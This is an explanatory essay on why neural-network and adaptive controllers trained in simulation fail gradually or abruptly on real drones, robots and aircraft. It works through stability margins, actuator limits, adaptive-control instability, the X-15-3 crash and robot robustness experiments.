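# Gradual and Abrupt Failure of Learned Controllers on Real Machines

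## What it means for a learned controller to fail gradually or abruptly

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. A training program tunes it by trial and error, whereas an engineer would once have worked out the rules by hand. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The controller is then used on a real drone, walking robot or fusion device, where conditions differ from the simulated ones, and it sometimes fails. If it fails gradually, performance declines for a while, and an operator may have time to notice and step in. If it fails abruptly, the machine runs well up to some point, then goes out of control and breaks after one small further change in conditions.

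### The controller, the machine and the gap

A quadcopter is a small drone with four propellers. Its attitude is its tilt and heading, and its attitude controller is the program that keeps it level or tilts it to make it travel. Control engineers call the drone the plant, their word for any physical machine or process under control, including a plasma. Hundreds of times a second, a gyroscope measures the drone's rotation, the controller computes four motor commands, the propellers change the drone's motion, and the gyroscope measures the result. This cycle is called a closed loop, and small errors can grow in it because every command affects the next reading. If a gust tips the drone to the left and the motors respond late, the correction may arrive when the drone is already swinging back to the right, and push it further over.

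Roboticists usually train such a controller with reinforcement learning. A program scores each simulated flight by adding up rewards (for example, points for staying level and deductions for jerky motion) and adjusts the network so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. They call the resulting function a policy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys the practice. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, and drone policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions in drone races.

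The simulated drone never matches the real one exactly, and any difference that affects performance counts as mismatch. For example, motor torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under heavy load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely model this, so a hard maneuver can require more torque than the real motors can produce. Parts also wear, and a wrong value for mass or friction can make the machine overshoot. Training can make the problem worse because it reinforces any behavior that scores well, even if it does so only because of an error in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that putting such a controller on a real robot can endanger the robot and the people near it. A common precaution is domain randomization, which varies simulated properties such as mass, motor strength and delay from flight to flight so that the controller tolerates a range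 of values. The real drone may still fall outside that range.

The survey separates the difference between the two environments (the mismatch) from the difference in how one policy performs in each. The second is the sim-to-real gap proper:

gap = |J(sim) − J(real)|

Here J is the expected total reward over a run, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A robust policy can have a small gap despite a large mismatch. But because J is an average, the same gap can result from kinds of failure that an operator needs to tell apart. For example, a policy might score 100 in every simulated flight. On one real drone it wobbles a bit and scores 90 every time. On another it scores 100 in nine flights out of ten, but in the tenth it flips, crashes and scores 0. The average is 90 on both drones, so the gap is 10 in both cases.

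### Where "graceful degradation" comes from

The phrase comes from computer engineering, and the idea is older than the phrase. *D825* (Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues, 1962) described a military computer that Burroughs had built from interchangeable modules, with up to four processors and sixteen memory units. When a module failed, the rest kept working, "perhaps at a reduced rate". The term appeared four years later, still in quotation marks, in NASA's *Spaceborne Multiprocessing Seminar* (1966), where three engineers from Autonetics compared computers for a crewed 420-day Mars mission. They liked modular designs because a failure might take away only part of the computing capability.

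Even early on, graceful degradation depended on detecting faults and responding in time, as well as on having spare modules. The Autonetics engineers estimated that during critical phases, such as entering Mars orbit, the computer would typically have at most five seconds to detect a fault, isolate it and switch to a backup. Their reliability simulation assumed that it would detect 99 percent of faults. Graceful degradation also requires that the machine still have modules to shed. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, 1975) lists resource exhaustion as one of four causes of crashes.

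*Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, defines brittleness, the opposite of gradual failure, as a "sudden and steep decline in performance", for instance when inputs or surroundings go outside the limits the system tolerates. The paper borrows the term from materials science, where a brittle material snaps while a ductile one deforms first. Its illustration compares a high-performing brittle system with a less brittle one that performs worse. This suggests a trade-off, but the curves are a sketch and not based on measurements. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) emphasizes surprise, with performance collapsing when events push a system beyond the variation it can handle.

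For a learned controller, graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as the mismatch grows, while the plant stays under control. Abrupt failure means that a small further change in conditions takes the plant from controlled to uncontrolled. These definitions keep the spirit of the computing terms, but a learned controller's possible failures are harder to list. The engineers at Burroughs designed their machine to survive the loss of a module, and they had a list of the modules. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* proposes using such a list to measure what the system still delivers under different combinations of failed components. A drone flying on a cold, weak battery has no broken module. Its mismatch is a matter of degree, nobody has a complete list of the possible mismatches, and no designer specified how the network's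 output should change as they grow. Domain randomization can encourage gradual degradation, but only measurement can show whether it did.

Safety engineers have further terms for what a system does when it has a fault. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) calls a system fail-safe if it stops its normal function and moves to a safe state, where it poses no unreasonable risk, and fail-operational if it keeps working at full performance. Graceful degradation corresponds to the taxonomy's term fail-degraded, which it illustrates with the limp-home mode that lets a car with an engine fault finish its trip at reduced speed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) calls a system fail-silent if it fails only by ceasing to deliver any output.

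Stolte and colleagues apply each of these labels relative to a stated combination of faults, and a single combination that the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system. They also treat faults as discrete and assume that the specification is adequate, but a sim-to-real mismatch tends to break both assumptions.

Whether silence is safe depends on the circumstances. Cutting the drone's power silences its controller, which is safe on the ground but makes the drone fall if it is fifty meters up. A neural network also doesn't go silent on its own. It computes motor commands from whatever numbers it receives, including readings unlike any in its training, so its characteristic failure is a wrong command delivered on time, which Avižienis and colleagues would class as a content failure. Something else has to silence it. One arrangement uses a runtime monitor, a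 separate program that watches the controller or the plant and raises an alarm, after which a simpler, better understood fallback controller takes over.

### Four questions inside one phrase

The phrase "sudden and steep" combines two measurements. A decline is steep if performance drops a lot for a small change in conditions, and sudden if it drops a lot in a short time. Someone who calls a controller's failures graceful may also mean that people can see them coming, or that they do little harm. Steepness, speed, visibility and damage are separate properties, and we can infer little about the others from any one of them.

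Steepness is how far performance falls with each step of extra mismatch. To measure it, an engineer could fly the same drone repeatedly, adding two milliseconds of delay each time, and plot the average tilt error. Shaw (2024), in *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design*, pictures performance as an island and objects to the model in which a system either works or is broken. Ideal performance is at the island's peak, the ground slopes down toward the water, and everything below the waterline is failure. On a gentle slope, the engineer sees the error grow from test to test and can stop. At a cliff, the last good flight looks much like the one before it. Control theorists measure the distance to such an edge as a stability margin, which is the extra delay or other mismatch that the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Even a gentle slope helps only if conditions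 worsen in small steps, and a drone may meet its worst gust on its first day outdoors.

Speed describes how quickly a single run goes from the first sign of trouble to the loss of the machine. It depends largely on the plant's physics. A drone that loses all thrust two meters up hits the floor in about 0.64 seconds, whatever the shape of its performance curve. A large tank with a bad level controller may take hours to overflow. The important quantity for an operator is the warning time, from the first detectable sign to the moment when damage can no longer be prevented. That moment often comes well before impact, when the plant leaves its recoverable region, the set of states from which its actuators are strong enough to bring it back.

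A failure is visible if it shows up in a signal that a person or device is monitoring, early enough to act. Avižienis and colleagues divide failures into signaled and unsignaled ones, and note that the detector can itself fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. Parhami's *From Defects to Failures* gives the example of a car's brakes. A weak joint in the piping breaks and the fluid leaks out. Without a working indicator light, the driver first learns of the problem when they press the pedal and the car slows less than it should. If the driver needs to stop at that moment, the warning comes at the same time as the failure. Parhami's general point is that a system's condition becomes easier to recognize from outside as it gets worse.

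A closed loop can further delay the detection of a failure. If one of the drone's motors weakens, the controller may keep the drone level by sending that motor larger commands. A pilot watching the tilt would see nothing wrong, but a program monitoring the motor commands could detect the fault. Whether a failure is visible therefore depends on who is watching and which signal they watch.

Damage depends on the surroundings. The same flip that breaks a propeller over a foam mat might blind someone in one eye over a crowd. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when the harm is comparable to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. The car-safety standard ISO 26262, on which Stolte's group builds, counts only injury to people as harm. That definition is too narrow for robots and fusion devices, because their owners may most want to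 avoid losing the machine itself.

These invented cases show how the answers can combine:

| Hypothetical case | Performance as mismatch grows | Speed of one failure | Visible in time? | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each added bit of payload makes a drone wobble slightly more, and the pilot lands it | Falls gradually | Slow | Yes | None |
| A furnace's temperature sensor drifts, so the controller runs the furnace hotter each week while the display reads normal | Falls gradually | Slow, over months | No | Serious: the lining fails |
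| Softer floors raise the share of a robot's walks that end in a fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 to 1 in 3 | Falls gradually on average | Fast, under a second | No | Moderate |
| Beyond a certain amount of pump wear, a tank's level starts to swing, and an alarm sounds | Drops steeply | Slow, over hours | Yes | None |
| A software update adds a few milliseconds of delay, and a drone that flew well yesterday flips above a crowd | Drops steeply | Fast | No | Serious |
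| The same update causes the same flip inside a netted cage with a foam floor | Drops steeply | Fast | No | A propeller |

Calling the furnace's failure "gradual" makes it sound safer than it is. Performance declines slowly, which leaves months to act, but the only instrument on display is the faulty one. The controller fails in the same way on both drones, and the cage is the only difference between the two cases.

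The walking robot is the hardest case for readers of published results. Its success rate declines smoothly from floor to floor, which would look like graceful degradation on a graph, but each fall takes less than a second. Sudden failures that become steadily more frequent can produce a smooth decline in the average, so a graph of average success cannot show how much warning an operator would have had of any one failure.

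### What each kind of evidence can show

Some people argue that AI built for a single engineering task is a safer substitute for general AI, partly because its failures are safe and visible enough for people to catch. If its failures are like that, most failures of learned controllers on real machines should be gradual losses of performance that appear in a signal somebody watches, with enough warning to prevent serious damage.

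Several kinds of evidence bear on that claim, and they address different questions. Control theory can prove where a loop becomes unstable, given a mathematical model of the plant, but the proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate. Experiments that increase the mismatch step by step measure steepness directly. Researchers can run thousands of trials if a second simulator stands in for the real machine, but then no hardware can break, and the trials include only the mismatches somebody thought to add.

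Laboratory trials expose the controller to real hardware and to mismatches that nobody anticipated. But they also tend to use nets, tethers and a person holding a stop button, which keep damage low however the controller behaves. In fusion devices and industrial plants, the controller operates for longer and the stakes are higher. Other protective systems surround it, though, so those systems may explain a record of few incidents.

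Accident reports are most informative about how fast a failure developed and how much damage it did, and good ones include a reconstruction of the last seconds from logs. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because failures caught in time are seldom reported and the machine may have run a mix of learned and conventional software. Tests of failure detectors mainly show how visible a failure is and how much warning it gives. The source of the test failures matters, because a detector that catches faults its designers injected may still miss a mismatch that none of them foresaw.

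## What control theory predicts

A single control loop can degrade gradually over most of a range of conditions and then fail abruptly at the end of it. The simplest example involves delay. Take a cart on a rail that moves at whatever speed its controller commands, and let y be its distance from where it should stand. Training in a simulator with no delay has produced a simple rule: command a speed of 20 times the error, back toward the target. On the real cart, each reading reaches the controller τ seconds late, so the cart obeys

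y′(t) = −20·y(t − τ)

where y′ is the rate at which y changes. To find out what happens to an error, engineers try a solution of the form e^(st), which leads to the characteristic equation

s + 20·e^(−sτ) = 0

The error decays if the real part of s is negative and grows if it is positive, at a rate set by the size of the real part. If s also has an imaginary part, the cart swings back and forth as the error changes. With any delay, the equation has infinitely many solutions, but the one with the largest real part outlasts the others and determines how the loop behaves.

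| Delay | What happens to an error | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|
| None | Decays at 20 per second without overshoot | Halves every 0.035 s |
| 18.4 ms | Decays at 54 per second; oscillation starts above this delay | Halves every 0.013 s |
| 50 ms | Swings, decaying at 6.4 per second | Halves every 0.11 s |
| 70 ms | Swings, decaying at 1.2 per second | Halves every 0.6 s |
| 78.5 ms | Swings at constant size | Neither |
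| 87.5 ms | Swings and grows | Doubles every 0.8 s |

A small delay makes errors decay faster. The decay rate doesn't fall back to its original 20 per second until the delay reaches about 32 milliseconds. A tester who measured only how fast the cart settles would judge that delay harmless, even though it is 40 percent of the maximum the loop can tolerate.

With a delay of 78.5 milliseconds, the cart swings back and forth about three times a second, and the delay equals exactly a quarter of one back-and-forth swing. The command meant for the largest error therefore arrives as the cart passes through its target, and carries it just as far out on the other side.

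That limit is the loop's delay margin. Another stability margin is the gain margin, where gain means the strength of the response to a given error. At a delay of 50 milliseconds, this cart stays stable if its motor responds up to 57 percent more strongly than the simulated one.

The decay rate passes smoothly through zero at the stability limit. With a delay of 77 milliseconds, errors halve about every four seconds, and at 80 milliseconds they double about every four seconds, so three extra milliseconds can keep the cart from ever settling. If the delay grows over weeks, an operator can watch the swings last longer and longer, but a software update that raises it from 25 to 85 milliseconds skips those intermediate stages.

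### How training uses up the margin

Suppose the training program penalizes the squared error, added up over time after a disturbance of size 1. With no delay and a gain of k, the error is e^(−kt) and the total penalty is 1/(2k), so a higher gain always lowers the penalty. But the delay margin is π/(2k), or π times the penalty, so halving the penalty also halves the margin. Raising the gain from 20 to 100 cuts the penalty from 0.025 to 0.005 and the margin from 78.5 milliseconds to 15.7. A real delay of 20 milliseconds, which would have little effect on the original cart, makes the cart with the higher gain unstable.

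Two common training choices keep the gain down. The first is to penalize effort. If the program also adds up the squared command, multiplied by a weight ρ, the total penalty becomes 1/(2k) + ρk/2, which is lowest at k = 1/√ρ. A weight of 1/400 gives the gain of 20 that the cart started with. Designers often add such penalties to get smoother motion, but they also provide some margin. The second choice is domain randomization. If simulated delays range up to 50 milliseconds, any gain above 31.4 is unstable in some of the runs and scores badly. This protects the cart from delays up to 50 milliseconds, but nothing in the training rewards leaving much margin beyond that.

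A more accurate simulator doesn't necessarily help a policy transfer to the real machine. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained policies to reach for targets with a robot arm. The policy chose joint positions, and a conventional low-level controller with adjustable stiffness and damping turned them into motor torques. Before training, they fitted the simulator to the real arm's motion separately for each setting. The fit was more than ten times closer with stiff, heavily damped settings than with the others. Yet policies trained with those settings transferred worst, and their main failure was rapid shaking of the joints. The low-level controller was stable when it followed smooth commands. The shaking appeared only when the policy reacted to the arm's motion, and it persisted when training varied the simulator's parameters by 10 percent.

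The shaking was close to all-or-nothing. Joint speed over the last two seconds typically varied by 0.001 radians per second in runs that settled, compared with 0.675 in runs that shook. The cart model only partly fits these results. Under that model, sending commands less often should act like extra delay and worsen the shaking, but when Bronars and colleagues slowed the policy from 100 commands a second to 10, the share of runs that shook fell from 21.8 percent to 5.0 percent. They suggest that the joints have time to settle between commands, so the policy reacts less to brief, unfamiliar readings.

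### Two ways an oscillation can begin

In the equation for the cart, swings grow forever past the edge of stability. On a real machine, they reach the actuator's limits, and the type of limit makes a large difference. Mathematicians call the point where steady behavior gives way to oscillation a Hopf bifurcation. It can be mild (supercritical) or dangerous (subcritical).

The mild form occurs if the cart's motor gets weaker, relative to the command, as it approaches full strength. Large swings then meet proportionally weaker corrections than small ones, and a weaker response tolerates more delay, so the swings stop growing. For a motor whose response flattens along a smooth S-curve, a standard approximation gives an oscillation of about 15 percent of full strength at a delay of 79 milliseconds and 27 percent at 80. The swings grow from zero as the delay increases, and they fade away if it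 drops back to 78 milliseconds.

Now suppose that the motor can reach any speed but its acceleration is limited. For small errors, the loop still becomes unstable at a delay of 78.5 milliseconds. A large swing, however, keeps the motor at its acceleration limit, where it lags behind its commands, and this lag acts like further delay. Large swings shrink if the motor starts to brake before the cart passes the target, which happens when 20τ is less than 1 (a delay under 50 milliseconds), and grow if it starts after. So at delays between 50 and 78.5 milliseconds, the loop recovers from small bumps, but a large enough bump sets off a growing swing.

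In a subcritical bifurcation, a large oscillation is already possible before the system reaches its stability limit, but tests with small disturbances don't reveal it. In the textbook case, the disturbance needed to trigger the oscillation shrinks to zero as the system approaches that limit. Once the oscillation starts, undoing the last small change in conditions may not stop it, because it can sustain itself well inside the range that those tests showed to be stable.

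### Running out of strength

A machine can also be lost without any oscillation. Consider a plant that runs away when left alone:

x′ = 3x + u

Here x is the deviation, u is the actuator's push, and an uncorrected deviation doubles every 0.23 seconds. A standing robot whose center of mass is 1.1 meters above the floor roughly obeys this equation. For this robot, x is the distance, in meters, from the middle of its feet to the spot where it would have to step to stop falling, and the strength of its ankles limits u.

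Let the actuator's limit be 0.6 in either direction. At x = 0.2 the plant pulls away at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which exactly matches the actuator's full effort. The recoverable region therefore runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and no controller, learned or hand-written, can bring the plant back from outside it. If the real actuator delivers 30 percent less than the simulated one, its limit is 0.42 and the region shrinks to ±0.14.

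A push to 0.15 then separates the two machines. In the simulator, full effort beats the runaway tendency by 0.15 and returns x to zero in about half a second. On the hardware the runaway tendency wins by 0.03, and the deviation follows

x = 0.14 + 0.01·e^(3t)

The push has already taken the machine out of the recoverable region, but a tenth of a second later x is still only 0.1535, so the machine seems to be holding its position. The value of x passes 0.2 after 0.6 seconds and 1.0 after 1.5 seconds.

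Ordinary operation would not have revealed the difference. If the controller commands u = −10x, even the weaker actuator reaches its limit only at a deviation of 0.042. For smaller deviations, the simulated and real machines behave identically, however long the test. To see the weakness, a tester would have to push the machine close to the boundary, almost to the point of losing control of it. From 0.13, returning to 0.042 takes 0.76 seconds on the hardware and 0.28 seconds in the simulator.

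Engineers can build the boundary into the controller. Valasek (2011), in *Adaptive Dynamic Inversion Control of Linear Plants*, works out the boundary for plants whose actuators have limited travel and adds a switching strategy that keeps the plant inside it. This protection depends on assuming the correct actuator limits. In this example, a scheme that assumed an actuator strength of 0.6 would place the boundary at 0.2 and treat the push to 0.15 as safe.

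### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

In the 1970s, control theorists had reason to expect that a controller optimized for a noisy environment would have some margin for error. Their standard method, linear-quadratic control, finds the rule that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. If the controller can measure every state variable of the plant exactly, this rule is guaranteed to remain stable with 60 degrees of extra lag, a sixth of an oscillation cycle, or with the plant's response reduced to half its expected strength.

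Real machines measure only some of their state variables, and with noise. Designers therefore add a Kalman filter, a program that estimates the rest using a model of the plant. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that a controller combined with a Kalman filter has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let m be the real actuator's strength divided by the modeled one, so that m = 1 is a perfect match. The loop can be stable only if

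m < 1 + 1/(d·f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

The designer chooses q, the weight on errors relative to effort, and σ, the assumed strength of the random disturbances acting on the plant. With both set to 1, an actuator 6 percent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. With both at 100, less than 0.7 percent is enough, and larger values can make the margin arbitrarily small. Raising these numbers therefore makes the design in this example more sensitive to error, although engineers of the time often raised them believing it had the opposite effect. Doyle also noted that the problem can occur in plants that are stable without control.

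Reinforcement learning solves a related problem when it searches for the policy with the highest expected reward under simulated noise. Doyle's result shows that even the best possible score in a simulator is no evidence of margin, so engineers have to measure the margin of each design. The result doesn't show that learned policies are fragile. Domain randomization over actuator strength would rule out the extreme cases, since a policy with a margin of 0.7 percent would crash in many of its training runs.

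The margin is harder to measure for a neural network. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, notes that the usual gain and phase margins apply to linear controllers, whose response is proportional to the error. For a controller that adjusts itself in flight, Dydek computes substitutes by finding how much modeling error, delay or unmodeled vibration a simulated aircraft can tolerate. A neural network isn't linear either. An engineer can still calculate its usual margins for small deviations around one operating condition, but the calculation can miss a failure that begins with a large bump, as the cart with a slow motor shows.

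### Controllers that adjust themselves

Adaptive controllers change their own settings during operation to suit a plant that the designer knows only roughly. By 1980 theorists had proved several such methods stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these proofs assumed the designer knew certain features of the plant's structure exactly. No physical machine satisfies that assumption, because every real plant has some fast vibration or lag that its model leaves out.

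The main test plant was simple, with one slow response that the controller's design accounted for and a fast, heavily damped one that it did not. In one simulation, the command signal included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the loop's corrections arrived exactly out of step. The adaptive settings and the plant's swings grew together at a steady pace, and the loop was violently unstable within 20 seconds. The loop remained stable with a slightly larger oscillation at half that frequency.

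A small persistent disturbance caused a failure that was much harder to see. Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant target of 2.0 and added an oscillation of size 0.5 to the plant's output. The output seemed to settle into a steady, modest error, but one of the controller's internal settings kept drifting, and within ten minutes the loop became unstable. The setting drifts because the controller updates it by multiplying the error by a measured signal and adding up the result over time. If both contain the same oscillation, their product contains the square of a sine wave, whose average is not zero, so the sum keeps growing.

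Making the disturbance smaller only postpones the failure. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time. Before the failure, the output appears to show a mild, stable loss of accuracy, and an observer would have to watch the internal setting to detect the coming instability. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should consider such methods only where they can guarantee stability some other way, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

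Theorists have since fixed much of this. Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper, recommended switching off adaptation when the incoming signals carry too little information to learn from. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, prove robustness to unmodeled dynamics with a method that keeps the adaptive settings within bounds, though only for linear plants whose state variables the controller can measure. The finding applies directly to controllers that keep learning during operation, but most neural-network controllers stop learning before they reach the real machine, so their weights can't drift in this way.

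### The loss of the X-15-3

By the time of these simulations, an adaptive controller had already contributed to a fatal crash. The X-15 was a rocket plane that the United States flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, to speeds above Mach 6 and altitudes above 350,000 feet. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in thick air but almost none at the top of a high flight. Two of the three aircraft used fixed control gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96, built by Minneapolis-Honeywell.

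The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a fixed rule, without a neural network or any training. Its gain changer raised the gain in each axis until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation grew too large. It therefore ran with almost no gain margin by design. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that this worked well on most flights. Pilots generally preferred the system to fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. They usually didn't notice when an electronic component failed, because the system had duplicate channels and fail-safe monitors, and its gain adjusted to compensate.

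The same NASA report describes flaws that closely match the subcritical case. The mechanical linkages had some slack, so small motions never reached the control surfaces. As the plane came back into thicker air, the gain could stay at its maximum, far above the stable value, and nothing happened until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack. The surfaces also could not turn faster than 26 degrees per second, so they lagged behind large commands, and the lag fed a self-sustaining oscillation. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one axis could remove control in the other, and pilots briefly lost roll control this way on two flights.

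On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence to the second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 drops from its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system; the data sent to the ground become erratic |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
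| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking maneuver begins, and during it the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 10:33:25 | The flight controller tells Adams the plane is in good shape |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The plane leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The plane begins to break up |

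Adams died in the accident. The final oscillation lasted 17 seconds, but the first signs of trouble came almost four minutes before the breakup. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from the oscillating control surfaces. They trace the accident to the experimental equipment, which nobody had tested for flight conditions. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off when the malfunctions appeared. A needle on Adams's display could also show two different quantities, and the evidence suggests that he misread it. He probably could have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control.

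In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later simulated the flight, modeling both the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The heading began to drift, as it had in 1967, but according to Dydek the simulated plane followed its planned altitude and speed fairly well for another two minutes before departing dramatically from both. The fault had reduced the right surface's usable travel from 30 degrees to 6. As with the weak actuator on the runaway plant, the reduction did little harm until the aircraft needed more travel than remained.

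In this account, the trouble started with the fault, not the adaptive controller. The fault made the aircraft behave very differently from the model used to design the controller, and adjusting a few gains couldn't make up for that. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which kept it from bringing the nose up out of the dive. Dydek and colleagues also tested a modern adaptive controller whose stability proof accounts for limits on actuator travel. With it, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed the maneuver.

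They also say that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation cannot support so strong a claim. They assumed the 80 percent loss because the electrical disturbance could have caused something like it, and they tested the new controller against that same assumed fault. They worked from the radio transcript, and their model reproduced neither the excessive wing-rocking nor the recovery from the spin. Their follow-up article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful, and describes how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might have led to the crash. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, by Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), gives failures of the electrical power and the instruments as much attention as the control system.

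*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, so we can't use it to estimate how often such systems fail. It does document how one failed. A high-gain loop on a fast machine compensated for the machine's problems until the actuators reached their limits, and then made those problems worse. A neural network trained to respond aggressively could do the same.

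### Which plants fail in which way

Much of this can be predicted from the plant and its actuators, without examining the controller. The most informative property is how the plant behaves with the control switched off. If it returns to rest or stays where it is, like the cart, even a weak actuator can bring it back from any deviation, given enough time and room. Instability then usually produces an oscillation whose size is limited by the actuator, though it can still break something. If deviations grow when the control is off, the actuator can bring the plant back only from within a boundary, whose distance from rest is the actuator's maximum push divided by the growth rate (0.6/3 = 0.2 in the example).

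The growth rate also limits how much delay any design can tolerate. If the controller responds in proportion to the deviation, no choice of gain can stabilize x′ = 3x + u once the delay reaches a third of a second. For a plant whose deviation grows ten times faster, the limit is 33 milliseconds. Because the growth is exponential, a sensor that can detect a deviation a tenth the size detects it only 0.77 seconds sooner in the slower case and 0.08 seconds sooner in the faster one.

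| Property | Gradual failure more likely | Abrupt failure more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Plant with the control off | Returns to rest or stays put | Runs away |
| Actuator reserve | Normal disturbances need a small part of its strength | Normal disturbances need most of it |
| Actuator at its limit | Gets weaker | Falls behind its commands |
| Slack in the mechanism | Little | Enough to hide an unstable gain |
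| Change in conditions | Creeps up | Arrives in one step |

A robot arm bolted to a bench belongs mostly in the middle column. A standing robot belongs in the right-hand column, and so does a fusion plasma stretched into a tall shape, because it drifts up or down at an accelerating rate unless magnets hold it in place. A quadcopter is harder to classify. Near hover, its tilt neither corrects itself nor grows on its own, so with enough height the motors could recover from almost any angle. At a height of two meters, the quadcopter would hit the floor before it could recover from a large tilt.

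## Experiments that increase the mismatch step by step

To find out where a particular learned controller fails, researchers freeze the trained policy, change one condition in steps, and run many trials at each step. They usually plot the success rate against the size of the change. Most of these experiments are done in simulation, and most of the curves slope down fairly gently. The curves don't show whether the individual failures were gradual or abrupt, and few of the studies recorded enough data to tell.

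### Loads, pushes, terrain and frozen computers

Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues (2026), in *HLO-AMP*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to pick up a box with both arms, carry it and put it down. In simulation, they counted a run as a success if the box ended up within half a meter of its target in 20 seconds. Under normal conditions the robot managed this in 80.7 percent of runs. They then scaled three conditions well beyond the training range:

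| Change (simulation) | Success relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Pushes three times as strong | 0.98 |
| Payload range tripled, to an average of 10.3 kg | 0.50 |
| Box dimensions changed by 15 percent | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Box dimensions changed by 30 percent | 0.65 to 0.75 |

The same controller has a nearly flat curve for pushes and a much steeper one for box size. A relative success of 0.50 means the robot completed about 40 percent of runs, because its success rate started at 80.7 percent.

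The curve for pushes is flat partly because the robot could usually pick the box up again after dropping it. It dropped the box at least once in 26.8 percent of normal runs and in 29.1 percent of runs with tripled pushes. Some runs also failed only because they were slow. Doubling the time limit raised normal success to 87.9 percent, which removes a bit over a third of the failures, although Sleiman and colleagues say that most of them would have succeeded with more time.

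A sweep can also start with a long range over which the success rate doesn't change. Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, loaded a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with 1 to 20 kilograms and commanded it to walk forward at one meter per second. On both smooth and rough slopes, with 100 trials per setting, every run with up to 9 kilograms succeeded, and the success rate fell beyond that. The robot was presumably using up its reserve of motor strength as the load rose to 9 kilograms, but the success rate doesn't measure that. The only extra load tested on hardware was 3 kilograms, well within the range where every simulated slope run succeeded.

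Performance can vary a lot even within the training range. In *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to copy human motions while adjusting its steps to a map of the ground's height. They tested five motions on eleven kinds of simulated terrain, all similar to the training terrain. The robot completed 94.0 percent of the 1,650 trials, fell in 2.4 percent, and stayed up but failed to follow the motion in the remaining 3.6 percent.

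Those totals don't show how steeply the success rate for running fell as the stairs got taller. Walking succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on every terrain. Running succeeded in 87 percent of trials on stairs with 5-centimeter risers, 73 percent at 10 centimeters and 30 percent at 15. Each of these figures comes from 30 trials, so it could be off by about 10 points. Of the 99 failures in the whole experiment, 38 came from two of the 55 combinations, running and cartwheels on the tallest stairs. The same controller would have had a much worse total in a test with more running.

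Wang and colleagues also corrupted the map while leaving the controller unchanged. Delaying the map by up to 100 milliseconds lowered the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, and a delay of 200 milliseconds lowered it to 83.1 percent. Replacing the map with zeros lowered the rate to 69.2 percent. Scrambling the map lowered it further, to 58.1 percent, because the controller acted on the false heights.

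Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity*, simulated a four-legged robot whose computer freezes at a random moment during a jump on the Moon. The joints hold their last commanded positions until the computer recovers. They ran 10,000 jumps for each entry in the table:

| Length of freeze (simulation) | Crashes on flat ground | Crashes on slopes |
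|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 s | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 s | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| 1.0 s | 16.7% | 20.3% |

The increase is smooth, but each entry is a count of jumps, and each jump was recorded only as a crash or not. Müller and colleagues counted even light contact between the robot's body and the ground as a crash, so the table doesn't measure damage.

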